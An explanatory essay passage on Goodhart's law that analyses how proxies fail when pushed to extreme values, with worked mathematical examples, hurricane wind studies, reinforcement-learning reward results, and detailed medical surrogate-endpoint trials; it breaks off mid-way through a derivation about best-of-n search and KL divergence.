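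Sport has a similar mechanism, because federations give their best juniors coaching and places in squads. If the extra coaching works, part of the link between youth and adult success exists because federations act on youth results, and using the proxy makes it a better predictor. Figures for the oldest junior category hint that this matters. In the 2023 review by Güllich and colleagues, 32.5% of international adults had been international juniors, 31.4% of adult medallists had been junior medallists, and 28.1% of adult gold medallists had been junior gold medallists. In the normal model, this share would drop steeply as the top group got smaller. The comparison is rough, since the figures come from different samples, and the share of juniors who reached the same level as adults does drop, from 25.3% of internationals to 16.3% of medallists.

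## How a real relationship ends at high values

If intensive early training lowers an athlete's later peak, good results at a young age could be an encouraging sign up to some level and a bad sign above it. A real relationship between proxy and goal can end like this for several reasons. It may curve so gently that it looks straight across the observed range. A different process may dominate past some value of the proxy. Or the search may reach a limit on what is possible.

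### A curve that looks straight

Suppose the goal G depends on the proxy x as follows:

G = x − 0.05x²

Someone measures x and the goal without error, for values of x spread evenly from 0 to 2, and fits a straight line. The best line, 0.033 + 0.9x, accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation in the goal (R-squared is 0.9992) and is never off by more than 0.034 in this range. But the goal peaks at 5 when x is 10 and falls back to zero at x = 20, where the line predicts about 18. Because the line always rises, an optimizer that relies on it will choose the largest x available, and if that is 20, the goal will be no higher than it was at x = 0.

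This is model insufficiency. The squared term lowers the goal by at most 0.2 in the observed range, but by 20 at x = 20. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same mistake in machine learning, where people assume a simple polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in their data.

A careful analyst might notice that the line is slightly too high at both ends of the range and too low in the middle, but this is harder with realistic data. If each measurement of the goal has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the analyst needs about 350 observations for an 80% chance of detecting the curve at the 5% significance level. Even detecting it doesn't show what the curve does at higher values. The formula 10 × (1 − e^(−x/10)) never turns down, yet it stays within 0.013 of the true goal everywhere between 0 and 2.

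| x | True goal | Straight line | Exponential formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 4.53 | 3.93 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.03 | 6.32 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 18.03 | 8.65 |

Even a perfect fit inside the range can't show which column is right outside it, because for any set of observations, some curves pass through every point and then rise, fall or level off.

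Penn State's statistics course *Extrapolation* gives a small real example. Researchers counted bacterial colonies on plates with up to 5.80 ml of urine and fitted a line that started at 16.1 colonies and rose by 1.6 per ml. At 11.60 ml, twice the highest amount in the data, the line predicted 34.8 colonies. The researchers then tested that amount and found about 15.1, fewer than the line predicts for no urine. We can't tell from one extra point whether the count curved downward gradually or whether something in the urine began to kill bacteria at a particular concentration.

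### A different process takes over

A threshold of that kind would be a regime change. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of it has two parts:

G = M + x, if M ≤ a

G = M + y, if M > a

M is the proxy and a is the threshold. x is now the goal minus the proxy at or below the threshold, and y is the same difference above it. Suppose a is 10, x is 0 and y is −8. A proxy value of 10 gives a goal value of 10, but a proxy value of 11 gives only 3, and the proxy has to reach 18 before the goal is back at 10. In this version, increasing the proxy still increases the goal on each side of the threshold, so an optimizer that can push the proxy far enough recovers the loss. A real regime change can be worse, because the slope may change as well.

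Data from below the threshold contain no information about y. In the quadratic example, more precise data would at least show that the line bends, but here someone could know the relationship perfectly up to 10 and still not know that it changes above 10.

The boundary between the two subtypes, regime change and model insufficiency, is blurry. If a single formula covers both sides of a threshold, one could call the straight line that fits below the threshold an insufficient model. Manheim and Garrabrant also count a nonlinearity in an ignored factor as a regime change, although the missing polynomial term in their account of model insufficiency is a nonlinearity too.

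They give two examples, both about wind. In one, an instrument reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, although the wind's true speed is still related to damage in the same way. If a wind of 70 metres per second (m/s) reads as 52 m/s, someone who learned how readings relate to damage in weaker winds will expect far too little damage.

The other example is how wind speed changes with height. Friction with the surface slows the air near the ground, so wind is stronger higher up, but this pattern changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the atmosphere that the surface directly affects. Powell, Vickery and Reinhold (2003), in *Reduced drag coefficient for high wind speeds in tropical cyclones*, found a similar change in hurricanes, using 331 wind profiles from instruments that aircraft had dropped near the eyewall, the ring of strongest winds. Average wind speed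 rose with the logarithm of height in the lowest 200 metres, peaked near 500 metres, then gradually weakened up to 3 kilometres. Someone who wanted the strongest wind and had data only from the lowest 200 metres would go as high as possible and end up well above the strongest wind. Friction explains the rise, but the decline occurs because the pressure differences driving the wind weaken with height in a hurricane's warm core.

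### A limit on what is possible

Garrabrant's example of a cloud of normally distributed points cut off by a circle doesn't fit neatly into either subtype. If the proxy and goal are both standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, cutting off every point more than 5 units from the centre removes only about one point in 5,000.

For most proxy values the circle makes no difference, and the expected goal is 0.8 times the proxy. But a point with proxy value m can have a goal value of at most √(25 − m²), a ceiling that falls as m rises. At m = 3 the ceiling is 4, well above the expected 2.4. At m = 4 it is 3, below the 3.2 that multiplying by 0.8 would give. The expected goal therefore peaks at about 2.7, near a proxy value of 3.7, and then falls. At m = 4.9 the goal cannot exceed 1.0, and at m = 5 it must be zero.

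Now let an optimizer draw points at random from inside the circle and keep the one with the highest proxy value.

| Points drawn | Typical top proxy value | Average goal value of that point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 1 million | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 million | 4.5 | 2.0 |

Larger samples help up to about 10,000 draws. After that, the falling ceiling outweighs the gain in proxy value, and choosing the draw with the highest proxy value from 100 million gives no better result than choosing it from 100.

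The decline is slow, though, and the chosen point is still far better than a random one, whose average goal value is zero. Reaching a proxy value of 4.9 by random drawing would take tens of trillions of points. The danger is greater for an optimizer that changes a design step by step in whatever direction raises the proxy, because it can reach the edge quickly.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied this kind of search in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, to earn a numerical reward. Karwowski and colleagues represent each policy as a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each situation. The achievable policies form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy reward and the true reward each rise steadily in their own fixed direction. If the two directions are less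 than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid also raises the true reward. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the face, and the true reward may then fall. Because neither reward changes its form, the limit on achievable policies is the only cause of this reversal.

In their experiments on small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. A drop was less likely when the proxy was similar to the true reward. The figure is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere, because they made the proxies by blending the true reward with a random one, but it does show that reaching a limit often does no harm.

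*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers limits that come from scarce resources. In its example, a content recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

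Suppose diversity and well-being start at 7 and revenue and engagement at 1, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement first raises the total, to 20 when all four are at 5. If the shift continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it a little further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. They acknowledge that this needn't be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. The loss can be arbitrarily large only if the missing attributes can get bad enough and gains in other attributes can't make up for them.

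### What a high correlation leaves open

A high overall correlation can't rule out any of these failures, because a few extreme cases like Wadlow barely change it. In a million cases where proxy and goal are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, about 32 have proxy values above 4, and their goal values average about 3.4. If all 32 had a goal value of −4 instead, the correlation would fall only to 0.799, but an optimizer that picked the case with the highest proxy value would get one of the worst cases in the set.

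El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for how high the correlation between proxy and goal must be when the gap between them is heavy-tailed. Selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation, can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, that limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too strict when the gap is normally distributed.

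One can also construct a worst case in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same small variance at every goal value, but has its heaviest tail where the goal value is lowest. The highest proxy scores then come from the lowest goal values, and the expected goal value falls without limit as selection gets stricter. Even a correlation very close to perfect doesn't rule this out, because the error's variance can be arbitrarily small.

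### When extrapolation is justified

People do extrapolate successfully, usually justifying it with something they know besides the fit, such as a well-tested law that covers the new range. Drug companies store samples at high temperatures to learn sooner how fast a drug breaks down, then calculate its life at room temperature using the Arrhenius equation, which relates reaction speed to temperature. With a commonly assumed value for the energy the reaction needs, a drug breaks down about five times as fast at 40°C as at 25°C, so six months at 40°C correspond to about thirty months at 25°C. The calculation fails if the heat causes a change that wouldn't happen at room temperature, such as melting. According to RAPS's *Convergence*, an article on a new international guideline for such tests, shelf life is based on long-term data from the recommended storage conditions, with limited extrapolation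 from accelerated tests as an option when long-term data are lacking.

Data close to the new range also help. In the quadratic example, the straight line is off by about 0.06 at x = 2.2, by 0.4 at x = 4 and by 18 at x = 20. If someone knows that the slope can change only slowly, extrapolating a short distance beyond the data is fairly safe. They can't learn this from the data alone, however, because a threshold could lie just past the last observation.

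Someone who understands the mechanism behind a relationship can sometimes predict where the relationship will end. For example, a person who knows that wind speed increases with height because friction with the surface slows the air near the ground will expect the increase to fade where friction no longer matters, even without data from those heights.

Partial understanding can mislead, as it did with the drag coefficient, which measures how much friction a given wind meets at the sea surface. Stronger winds make the sea rougher, which increases drag. Scientists had no measurements in winds much above 25 m/s, so they assumed the coefficient kept rising and used this assumption to forecast hurricane intensity and storm surges. Powell and colleagues found that it stopped rising at about hurricane force, 33 m/s, and was much lower at 51 m/s. They suggested that foam spreads over the water in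 such winds and forms a slippery layer, a process that hardly matters in weaker winds.

Their own result depended on an extrapolation, though. They inferred drag from how wind speed changed with height, using a law that holds under certain conditions. Richter, Wainwright and colleagues (2021) argue in *Potential low bias in high-wind drag coefficient inferred from dropsonde data* that these conditions fail near the eyewall and that the method probably underestimates the drag coefficient. *Hurricane Air-Sea Drag Saturation and Sea-state Dependence Revealed by Surface Drones* reports direct measurements from 11 Atlantic hurricanes, which confirm that the coefficient levels off above 30 m/s but show no appreciable fall. Those measurements stop at 44 m/s, so they don't show what happens at 51 m/s.

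## Medical markers pushed past their ordinary range

Medicine has some of the most direct evidence on what happens when people push a proxy beyond the range where they have seen it work, because doctors can test this by experiment. They can push a blood measurement to an unusual level in half of a group of patients, aim for an ordinary level in the other half, and count the deaths in each.

The proxy in these trials is a surrogate endpoint, a marker that stands in for an outcome such as death or fracture. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which markers can support drug approval. The legal definition in FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* covers any marker that is "not itself a direct measurement of clinical benefit" but predicts it. A marker known to predict benefit can support ordinary approval, while one that is only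 "reasonably likely" to do so can support accelerated approval, which is for serious illnesses.

Trials use surrogates to save time and money. According to *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, an article from the think tank IFP, an osteoporosis trial that counts fractures typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants, often lasts three to five years, and costs more than $500 million. A trial that measured bone density instead might need 500 to 1,000 participants, less than 18 months, and under $100 million.

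### How researchers validate a marker

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard. A marker is a valid surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. *Informed decision‐making* sets out the conditions he derived from this. The marker must predict the outcome, an effect on the marker must bring a change in average risk, and the marker must capture all of the treatment's effect:

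risk of outcome, given marker and treatment = risk of outcome, given marker alone

If blood pressure met this last condition for strokes, two patients with the same blood pressure would have the same risk of stroke, whether or not they took a drug to reach it. The condition would fail if the drug also caused strokes by some route other than blood pressure.

*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* notes that a single trial usually has too few patients to show that a drug has no effect on the outcome beyond its effect on the marker. A marker can also meet Prentice's conditions without causing the outcome, because, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains, the conditions ignore common causes of the two. Suppose poor general health both lowers a patient's haemoglobin and shortens his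 life. Patients with more haemoglobin will then live longer, but a drug that raises haemoglobin may do nothing for them, or may kill some of them. When a drug improves a marker associated with better outcomes but makes outcomes worse, statisticians call it the surrogate paradox.

Researchers now prefer to compare many trials by plotting each one as a point on a graph, with the drug's effect on the marker on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density*, did this with 22 placebo-controlled osteoporosis trials and 122,235 participants. In the 14 trials that had two-year scans and recorded spinal fractures, the difference in hip density between drug and placebo groups accounted for 73% of the variation in how much the drugs reduced those fractures. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence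 interval from 33% to 84%.

In the same graph, the trials predict a significant reduction in spinal fractures if a drug raises hip density by at least 1.43 percentage points more than placebo over two years. For all fractures that cause symptoms, the threshold is 2.04 points. In December 2025 the FDA accepted two-year change in hip density as a validated surrogate for use in trials of post-menopausal women with osteoporosis at risk of fracture (FDA, 2025).

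*Study: Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses* (Craven, 2024) reports that more than half of the non-cancer markers in FDA's table for adults have no meta-analysis of trials linking the effect on the marker to an effect on patients. In its 2026 draft guidance on evidence of effectiveness, FDA prefers a clinical endpoint, which measures the outcome itself, "when feasible" and treats a surrogate as an alternative (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

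### Why one dose doesn't vouch for another

Suppose each unit of a drug raises a marker by one unit, and each unit of the marker benefits the patient by 2 points. The drug also harms the patient in a way that doesn't involve the marker, by 0.2 points times the square of the dose. At a dose of 1, the patient gains 1.8 points overall, which is 90% of the benefit from the marker, and a trial would probably find the marker a good surrogate. At a dose of 10, the overall gain is zero, and at 12 the patient loses 4.8 points.

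In this example a high marker value is never harmful. But a plot of patients' health against the marker would look the same if the drug had no side effects and high marker values did the damage, because with one drug, dose and marker rise together. Either way, the marker stops tracking health at high values, and a doctor who chooses doses by the marker alone will harm patients. The difference matters when trying to reach the same marker value with a different drug.

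The best evidence comes from a second drug that brings the marker to the same level through a different mechanism. Researchers can also compare patients who reached the same level on different doses, or patients who had the same target but reached different levels. These comparisons are weaker because nobody assigned the levels at random, and the patients who need the largest doses are often the sickest.

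The five best-known failures are these:

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Marker reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riggs and colleagues, 1990 | 202 women with osteoporosis | Fluoride or placebo | Spine density 35% higher with fluoride | 72 or 24 fractures outside the spine |
| CHOIR, 2006 | 1,432 with kidney disease | Haemoglobin target of 13.5 or 11.3 g/dL | 12.6 or 11.3 g/dL | 125 or 97 deaths and serious cardiovascular events |
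| ILLUMINATE, 2007 | 15,067 at high cardiovascular risk | Torcetrapib or placebo, both with a statin | HDL cholesterol up 72% with torcetrapib | 93 or 59 deaths |
| ACCORD, 2008 | 10,251 with type 2 diabetes | HbA1c target below 6.0%, or 7.0–7.9% | 6.4% or 7.5% | 257 or 203 deaths |
| TREAT, 2009 | 4,038 with diabetes and kidney disease | Haemoglobin target of 13 g/dL, or placebo | 12.5 or 10.6 g/dL | 101 or 53 strokes |

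### Torcetrapib and fluoride

HDL particles carry cholesterol away from artery walls, and over most of the range, people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL cholesterol by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL. In the ILLUMINATE trial, it also lowered LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in arteries, by 25%. Although both markers improved, patients on the drug had 25% more major cardiovascular events and 58% more deaths than the control group.

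Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. These effects don't depend on HDL, and later CETP blockers largely lack them. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL cholesterol in a trial of about 12,000 people and caused no excess deaths. Anacetrapib also doubled it, in a trial of 30,449, and reduced major coronary events by 9%. Both drugs raised HDL to higher levels than torcetrapib had, without the harm, which is strong evidence that torcetrapib's harm came from something other than the rise in HDL.

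But evacetrapib didn't prevent heart attacks either. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues found that people who inherit a gene variant that raises HDL cholesterol have as many heart attacks as everyone else. HDL cholesterol seems to be mostly a sign of good health, not a cause of it. If so, raising it a little would do no more good than raising it a lot. That makes torcetrapib a case of causal Goodhart with a side effect, and a poor example of extremal Goodhart, although people often cite it as one.

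Lawrence Riggs and colleagues gave women with osteoporosis either 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo for four years. Both groups also took calcium. Fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone, but lowered it by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone. The fluoride group had 163 new spinal fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that could be due to chance, but the fluoride group had three times as many fractures elsewhere.

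According to IFP, fluoride replaces part of the bone mineral to form fluorapatite, which makes the bone denser but more brittle. Density had been a reasonable guide to strength because denser bone usually contained more of the same material, but fluoride changed the material. Other osteoporosis drugs slow the breakdown of bone or stimulate new growth. Romosozumab, for example, raised hip density by about 6% in a year, and the drop in fractures was within the range that Vilaca and colleagues would predict from other drugs. A large gain in hip density is therefore not harmful in itself. No current drug raises spine density by close to 35%, so the comparison can't show whether a gain that large would be safe if it came from ordinary bone.

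The evidence on dose is mixed. Kleerekoper tested the same 75 mg in 84 women and also found no reduction in spinal fractures. *Effect of fluoride on postmenopausal osteoporosis*, an exchange of letters by Kanis, Mallette and colleagues, includes the objection that the design of Riggs's trial may have magnified the risks and minimized the benefits. A meta-analysis by Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000), *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*, found that higher doses led to more fractures outside the spine and made no difference to spinal fractures. Another meta-analysis, cited in *The Role of Trace Elements and Minerals in Osteoporosis*, found fewer fractures only at low daily intakes. If that is right, density gained from fluoride helps up to some dose and does harm above it.

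Fluoride would probably have passed the new density test. Density rose 10% and 12% at the two hip sites in Riggs's trial, at least five times the gain of about 2 percentage points that now predicts fewer fractures. The comparison is rough, because the scans covered slightly different areas and Riggs's trial was longer. IFP calls fluoride a mechanistic exception and argues that a similar compound would not reach patients today, because developers must first show in an animal model that density and strength rise together. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on laboratory tests that break animals' bones rather than on the agreement among 22 trials, none of which tested fluoride. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, also warns that a drug with a new mechanism may need additional evidence.

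A surrogate can also correctly predict the outcome it stands in for but fail to reveal a drug's effect on a different one. Odanacatib increased bone density and reduced fractures about as much as the graph would predict, but Merck abandoned it after an analysis showed more strokes. The programme had enrolled more than 16,000 women. A bone density trial of 500 to 1,000 women would have had little chance of detecting the increase in strokes.

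### Haemoglobin and blood sugar

Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so patients become anaemic. Synthetic versions of the hormone reduce the need for transfusions and improve quality of life. In observational studies, kidney patients whose haemoglobin was above 12 g/dL had fewer cardiovascular complications, so doctors had reason to aim for the levels of healthy people. The CHOIR investigators expected a target of 13.5 g/dL to reduce complications and deaths.

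*Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports the opposite. Events occurred at a 34% higher rate in the high-target group (hazard ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74), while quality of life improved equally in both groups. The monitoring board stopped the trial early because it had almost no chance of showing a benefit. The results call for some caution because more patients in the high-target group had a history of high blood pressure, and 38% of all patients withdrew before the end without having had an event.

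TREAT was larger and compared darbepoetin, a longer-acting relative of the hormone, with a placebo. Patients on placebo received the drug only if their haemoglobin fell below 9. *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13* gives the trial's hazard ratios as 1.05 for death or a cardiovascular event, which is compatible with no difference, and 1.92 for stroke. When the *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* pooled the trials in patients not on dialysis, those with higher targets had 24% more cardiovascular events and no clear difference in deaths.

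High haemoglobin itself could plausibly cause harm, because thicker blood may clot more easily. But the high-target patients in CHOIR also took nearly twice as much of the drug, 11,215 units a week against 6,276. In a later analysis of CHOIR, Lynda Szczech and colleagues found that patients on high doses did worse, and that once they allowed for dose, the higher target no longer clearly predicted harm. David Goodkin and colleagues found that dialysis patients whose haemoglobin was above 12 without the drug had no higher mortality than other patients. Both findings suggest that the drug, rather than high haemoglobin, caused the harm, but neither is conclusive. Patients who need high doses because they respond poorly to the drug often have inflammation or another illness that raises their risk anyway, and those who need none have unusually healthy marrow. *Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease*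 still lists dose, other effects of the drug and underlying inflammation as possible causes.

A trial could separate the possible causes by bringing patients to 13.5 with a drug that works differently. Newer pills make the body produce more of its own erythropoietin, but their large trials mostly aimed for the moderate levels that doctors now consider safe. Regulators could act without knowing the cause. In 2011 the FDA dropped its target range and advised using the lowest dose that reduces the need for transfusions, according to *Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents in the Management of Anemia*.

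The argument over ACCORD is similar. HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, reflects average blood sugar over about three months. In the British UKPDS trial, newly diagnosed patients on intensive treatment averaged an HbA1c of about 7.0%, compared with 7.9% on conventional treatment, and had less damage to their eyes and kidneys. ACCORD's intensive treatment aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% in patients who had typically had diabetes for ten years and were at high risk of heart disease. The intensive group had 10% fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths than the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance. It also had 22% more deaths overall. The confidence interval for that increase runs from 1% to 46%, so chance could explain it too, though less easily.

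An HbA1c of 6.4% was unusually low for people with long-standing diabetes, who could reach it only by taking several drugs at once, even though most healthy adults are below 5.7%. Similarly, a haemoglobin level of 13.5 g/dL is ordinary in healthy adults but unusual in people with kidney disease. In both trials, doctors moved the marker towards a healthy person's value, but the patients still differed from healthy people in most other ways.

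The ADVANCE trial provides a comparison that the haemoglobin studies lack, because it reached an HbA1c of 6.5% with a different set of drugs and a slower schedule. Among its 11,140 patients, 8.9% of the intensive group died, compared with 9.6% of the standard group. The analysis of ACCORD by HbA1c level achieved is also evidence against low blood sugar as the cause of the extra deaths. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the extra deaths in ACCORD's intensive group occurred only among patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%, meaning the treatment hadn't worked for them.

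Low blood sugar, or hypoglycaemia, was an obvious possible cause, because an average like HbA1c can hide dangerous episodes and they were more common under intensive treatment. But few deaths followed directly from one. *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes* notes that among patients who had had a severe episode, yearly mortality was higher under standard treatment. Undetected episodes remain a possible cause. Weight gain, particular drug combinations and the speed of the HbA1c reduction are others, but no analysis has established any of them. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* finds lower mortality under intensive treatment after adjusting for patients who switched treatment, though this adjustment relies on assumptions that the original comparison doesn't need. The best reading is that an HbA1c near 6.5% is not itself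 deadly, but that something about how ACCORD brought patients to that level may have been.

### U-shaped curves in whole populations

Population studies suggest that some markers fail as proxies at extreme values even when no drug is involved. In *High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox*, a study of 631,762 people in Ontario, men with HDL cholesterol above 90 mg/dL were 72% more likely to die of non-cardiovascular causes than men at 41 to 50. For women above 90, the increase was 32%. Men at or below 30 also had a raised risk, so the curve is U-shaped. In two Copenhagen studies, men at 116 mg/dL or above had about twice the death rate of men at the HDL level with the lowest mortality. Ryu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Extremely high HDL cholesterol paradoxically increases the risk of all-cause mortality*, found that men with extremely high levels had higher mortality in a Korean sample of 173,195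 people without diabetes.

Results differ between studies. *Is a High HDL-Cholesterol Level Always Beneficial?* discusses six American cohorts in which coronary risk levelled off above 90 mg/dL in men and 75 in women, and the extra deaths among men with very high levels shrank after adjustment for other risk factors. Heavy drinking could help explain Ontario's excess of non-cardiovascular deaths, because it raises HDL cholesterol and kills people in other ways. The Ontario researchers still found a higher risk after adjusting for alcohol, but people tend to under-report how much they drink. Rare gene variants are another possible explanation. Some carriers of variants in SCARB1, the gene for a receptor that takes cholesterol from HDL into the liver, have very high HDL cholesterol and more heart disease, apparently because their HDL particles can't deliver cholesterol to the liver.

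An insurer who only wants to pick healthy customers doesn't need to know which explanation is right. If the curve is real, choosing the people with the highest HDL cholesterol gives a worse result than choosing people with moderately high levels, which is extremal Goodhart through selection alone. A doctor deciding whether to raise a patient's HDL does need to know which explanation is right, but can't find out from the curve.

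Such a curve can mislead doctors, as it does for LDL cholesterol. In a Danish study of 108,243 people published in 2020, mortality was lowest at an LDL level of about 140 mg/dL and higher on both sides. Doctors who used that level as a target would leave untreated many people they now treat. But cancer, malnutrition and other illnesses lower LDL, so some people have very low levels because they are dying. Trials can remove this problem by assigning LDL levels at random.

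### Markers that kept working

| Trial | Patients | Marker reached, intensive or control | Main outcome, intensive or control | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOURIER, 2017 | 27,564 with arterial disease, on statins | LDL of 30 or about 90 mg/dL | 9.8% or 11.3% | 0.85 |
| VESALIUS-CV, 2025 | 12,257 with arterial disease or high-risk diabetes, but no heart attack or stroke | LDL of 45 or 109 mg/dL | 6.2% or 8.0% | 0.75 |
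| SPRINT, 2015 | 9,361 at high cardiovascular risk, without diabetes | Systolic pressure of 121 or 136 mm Hg | 1.65% or 2.19% a year | 0.75 |
| BPROAD, 2024 | 12,821 with type 2 diabetes | Systolic pressure of 122 or 133 mm Hg | 1.65% or 2.09% a year | 0.79 |

FOURIER and VESALIUS-CV both tested evolocumab, an antibody against PCSK9, a protein that reduces the liver's ability to clear LDL from the blood. Patients in FOURIER had LDL of 92 mg/dL on statins, and evolocumab lowered it by 59%, to a level that hardly any adult in a rich country has naturally. *Management of Dyslipidemia in Type 2 Diabetes* reports 20% fewer cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes combined over 2.2 years. Heart attacks and strokes fell, but deaths did not (hazard ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.19). About a tenth of the patients got below 20 mg/dL, and their risk was lower still. Patients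 weren't randomly assigned to the LDL levels they reached, which weakens this last finding, but it agrees with the randomized comparison.

VESALIUS-CV extended testing to patients who hadn't yet had a heart attack or stroke, but it didn't lower LDL further than FOURIER had. *A narrative review of PCSK9 inhibitors* reports no significant safety differences over a median of 4.6 years. The main worry about very low LDL had been bleeding in the brain, since cell membranes need cholesterol. *PCSK9 Inhibition* finds no sign of more brain haemorrhages in a large trial of alirocumab, a second PCSK9 antibody, which reduced cardiovascular events by 15%.

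LDL had a much better record than HDL before anyone pushed it this far. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen and colleagues reported that Black Americans born with a disabled copy of the PCSK9 gene had 28% less LDL cholesterol and 88% fewer coronary events than those without one. Their LDL had been low since birth, which gave researchers a natural preview of what a drug that blocked PCSK9 would do. Statins, which slow cholesterol production, and ezetimibe, which blocks its absorption from food, reduce heart attacks by about the same amount for each unit they lower LDL. Since these drugs have different mechanisms and side effects, the drop in LDL is probably what prevents the heart attacks. Researchers also lowered LDL in steps over about 25 years and counted heart attacks at each step.

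Even so, torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter and increased deaths, and evacetrapib lowered it by about a third without preventing heart attacks over roughly two years. LDL is a reliable surrogate for drugs that clear it by known routes and have few other effects. Galli, Sciarretta and Crea (2025), in *VESALIUS keeps revolutionizing medicine*, point out that PCSK9 antibodies also lower lipoprotein(a), another risk factor, by 19% to 27%, so lower LDL may not explain all of their benefit.

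A U-shaped curve for blood pressure led to a similar argument. In a registry of 22,672 patients with stable coronary disease, those with treated systolic pressure below 120 mm Hg had 56% more cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes than those at 120 to 129. Some cardiologists concluded that treatment could deprive the heart of blood. But in the SPRINT trial, patients randomly assigned to a target below 120 had 25% fewer cardiovascular events and 27% fewer deaths than those assigned to a target below 140. ACCORD had tested the same two targets in 4,733 diabetic patients, but the reduction in events was too small to rule out chance. BPROAD repeated the comparison in nearly three times as many diabetic patients, and those with the lower target had 21% fewer events. A failing heart can lower blood pressure, which probably explains much of the registry result.

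Lowering blood pressure further also caused harms. The intensive group in SPRINT had more cases of fainting, dangerously low blood pressure and acute kidney injury, and the one in BPROAD had more cases of high potassium and symptomatic low blood pressure. The trials counted these harms alongside the benefits, which a trial that measured only blood pressure could not have done.

Average systolic pressure in the trials' intensive groups was just above 120, which is ordinary for a healthy adult, and SPRINT excluded anyone whose systolic pressure was below 110 on standing. The trials therefore don't show that very low pressure is safe. SPRINT's staff also measured pressure with an automatic device after the patient had rested, often alone in the room, which tends to give lower readings than a hurried clinic visit. A doctor who aims for 120 on ordinary clinic readings may therefore push a patient's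 pressure lower than SPRINT did.

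## How optimizing shifts the cases a proxy must judge

A doctor who pushes a marker to an unusual level has to interpret it in patients unlike those researchers first studied. Any search for high proxy values similarly leads to cases unlike those used to test the proxy.

Distribution shift caused by an optimizer differs from other shifts because a search for high scores favours errors in one direction. An overrated case is more likely to get the highest score than an underrated one. When a hospital buys a new scanner, by contrast, a diagnostic program's errors may grow, but nothing biases them towards finding patients healthy. Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025), in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, conclude that a model's average accuracy on random test designs can't guarantee that the design an optimizer picks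 will be reliable.

Suppose 1,000 designs are all equally good, and a model scores them with errors that average zero. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for 990 familiar designs and 1 for 10 unfamiliar ones. The typical (root-mean-square) error over the pool is only 0.14. But the top scorer will be one of the 10 unfamiliar designs about 99% of the time, and the model will overrate it by about 1.5 on average.

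### Three ways to search

KL divergence measures how far a search has moved from ordinary cases. Let p(y) be the probability that a base process, such as a language model before further training, produces output y, and let q(y) be its probability after the search. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs drawn from q

Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. If the search changes nothing, the divergence is zero. If it always returns an output that used to appear 2% of the time, the divergence is log 50, or about 3.9 nats.

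The simplest search draws n outputs from the base process and keeps the one with the highest score. To see how far this moves, let u be the share of base outputs that score below a given output. For ordinary outputs u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while for the best of n its density is n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

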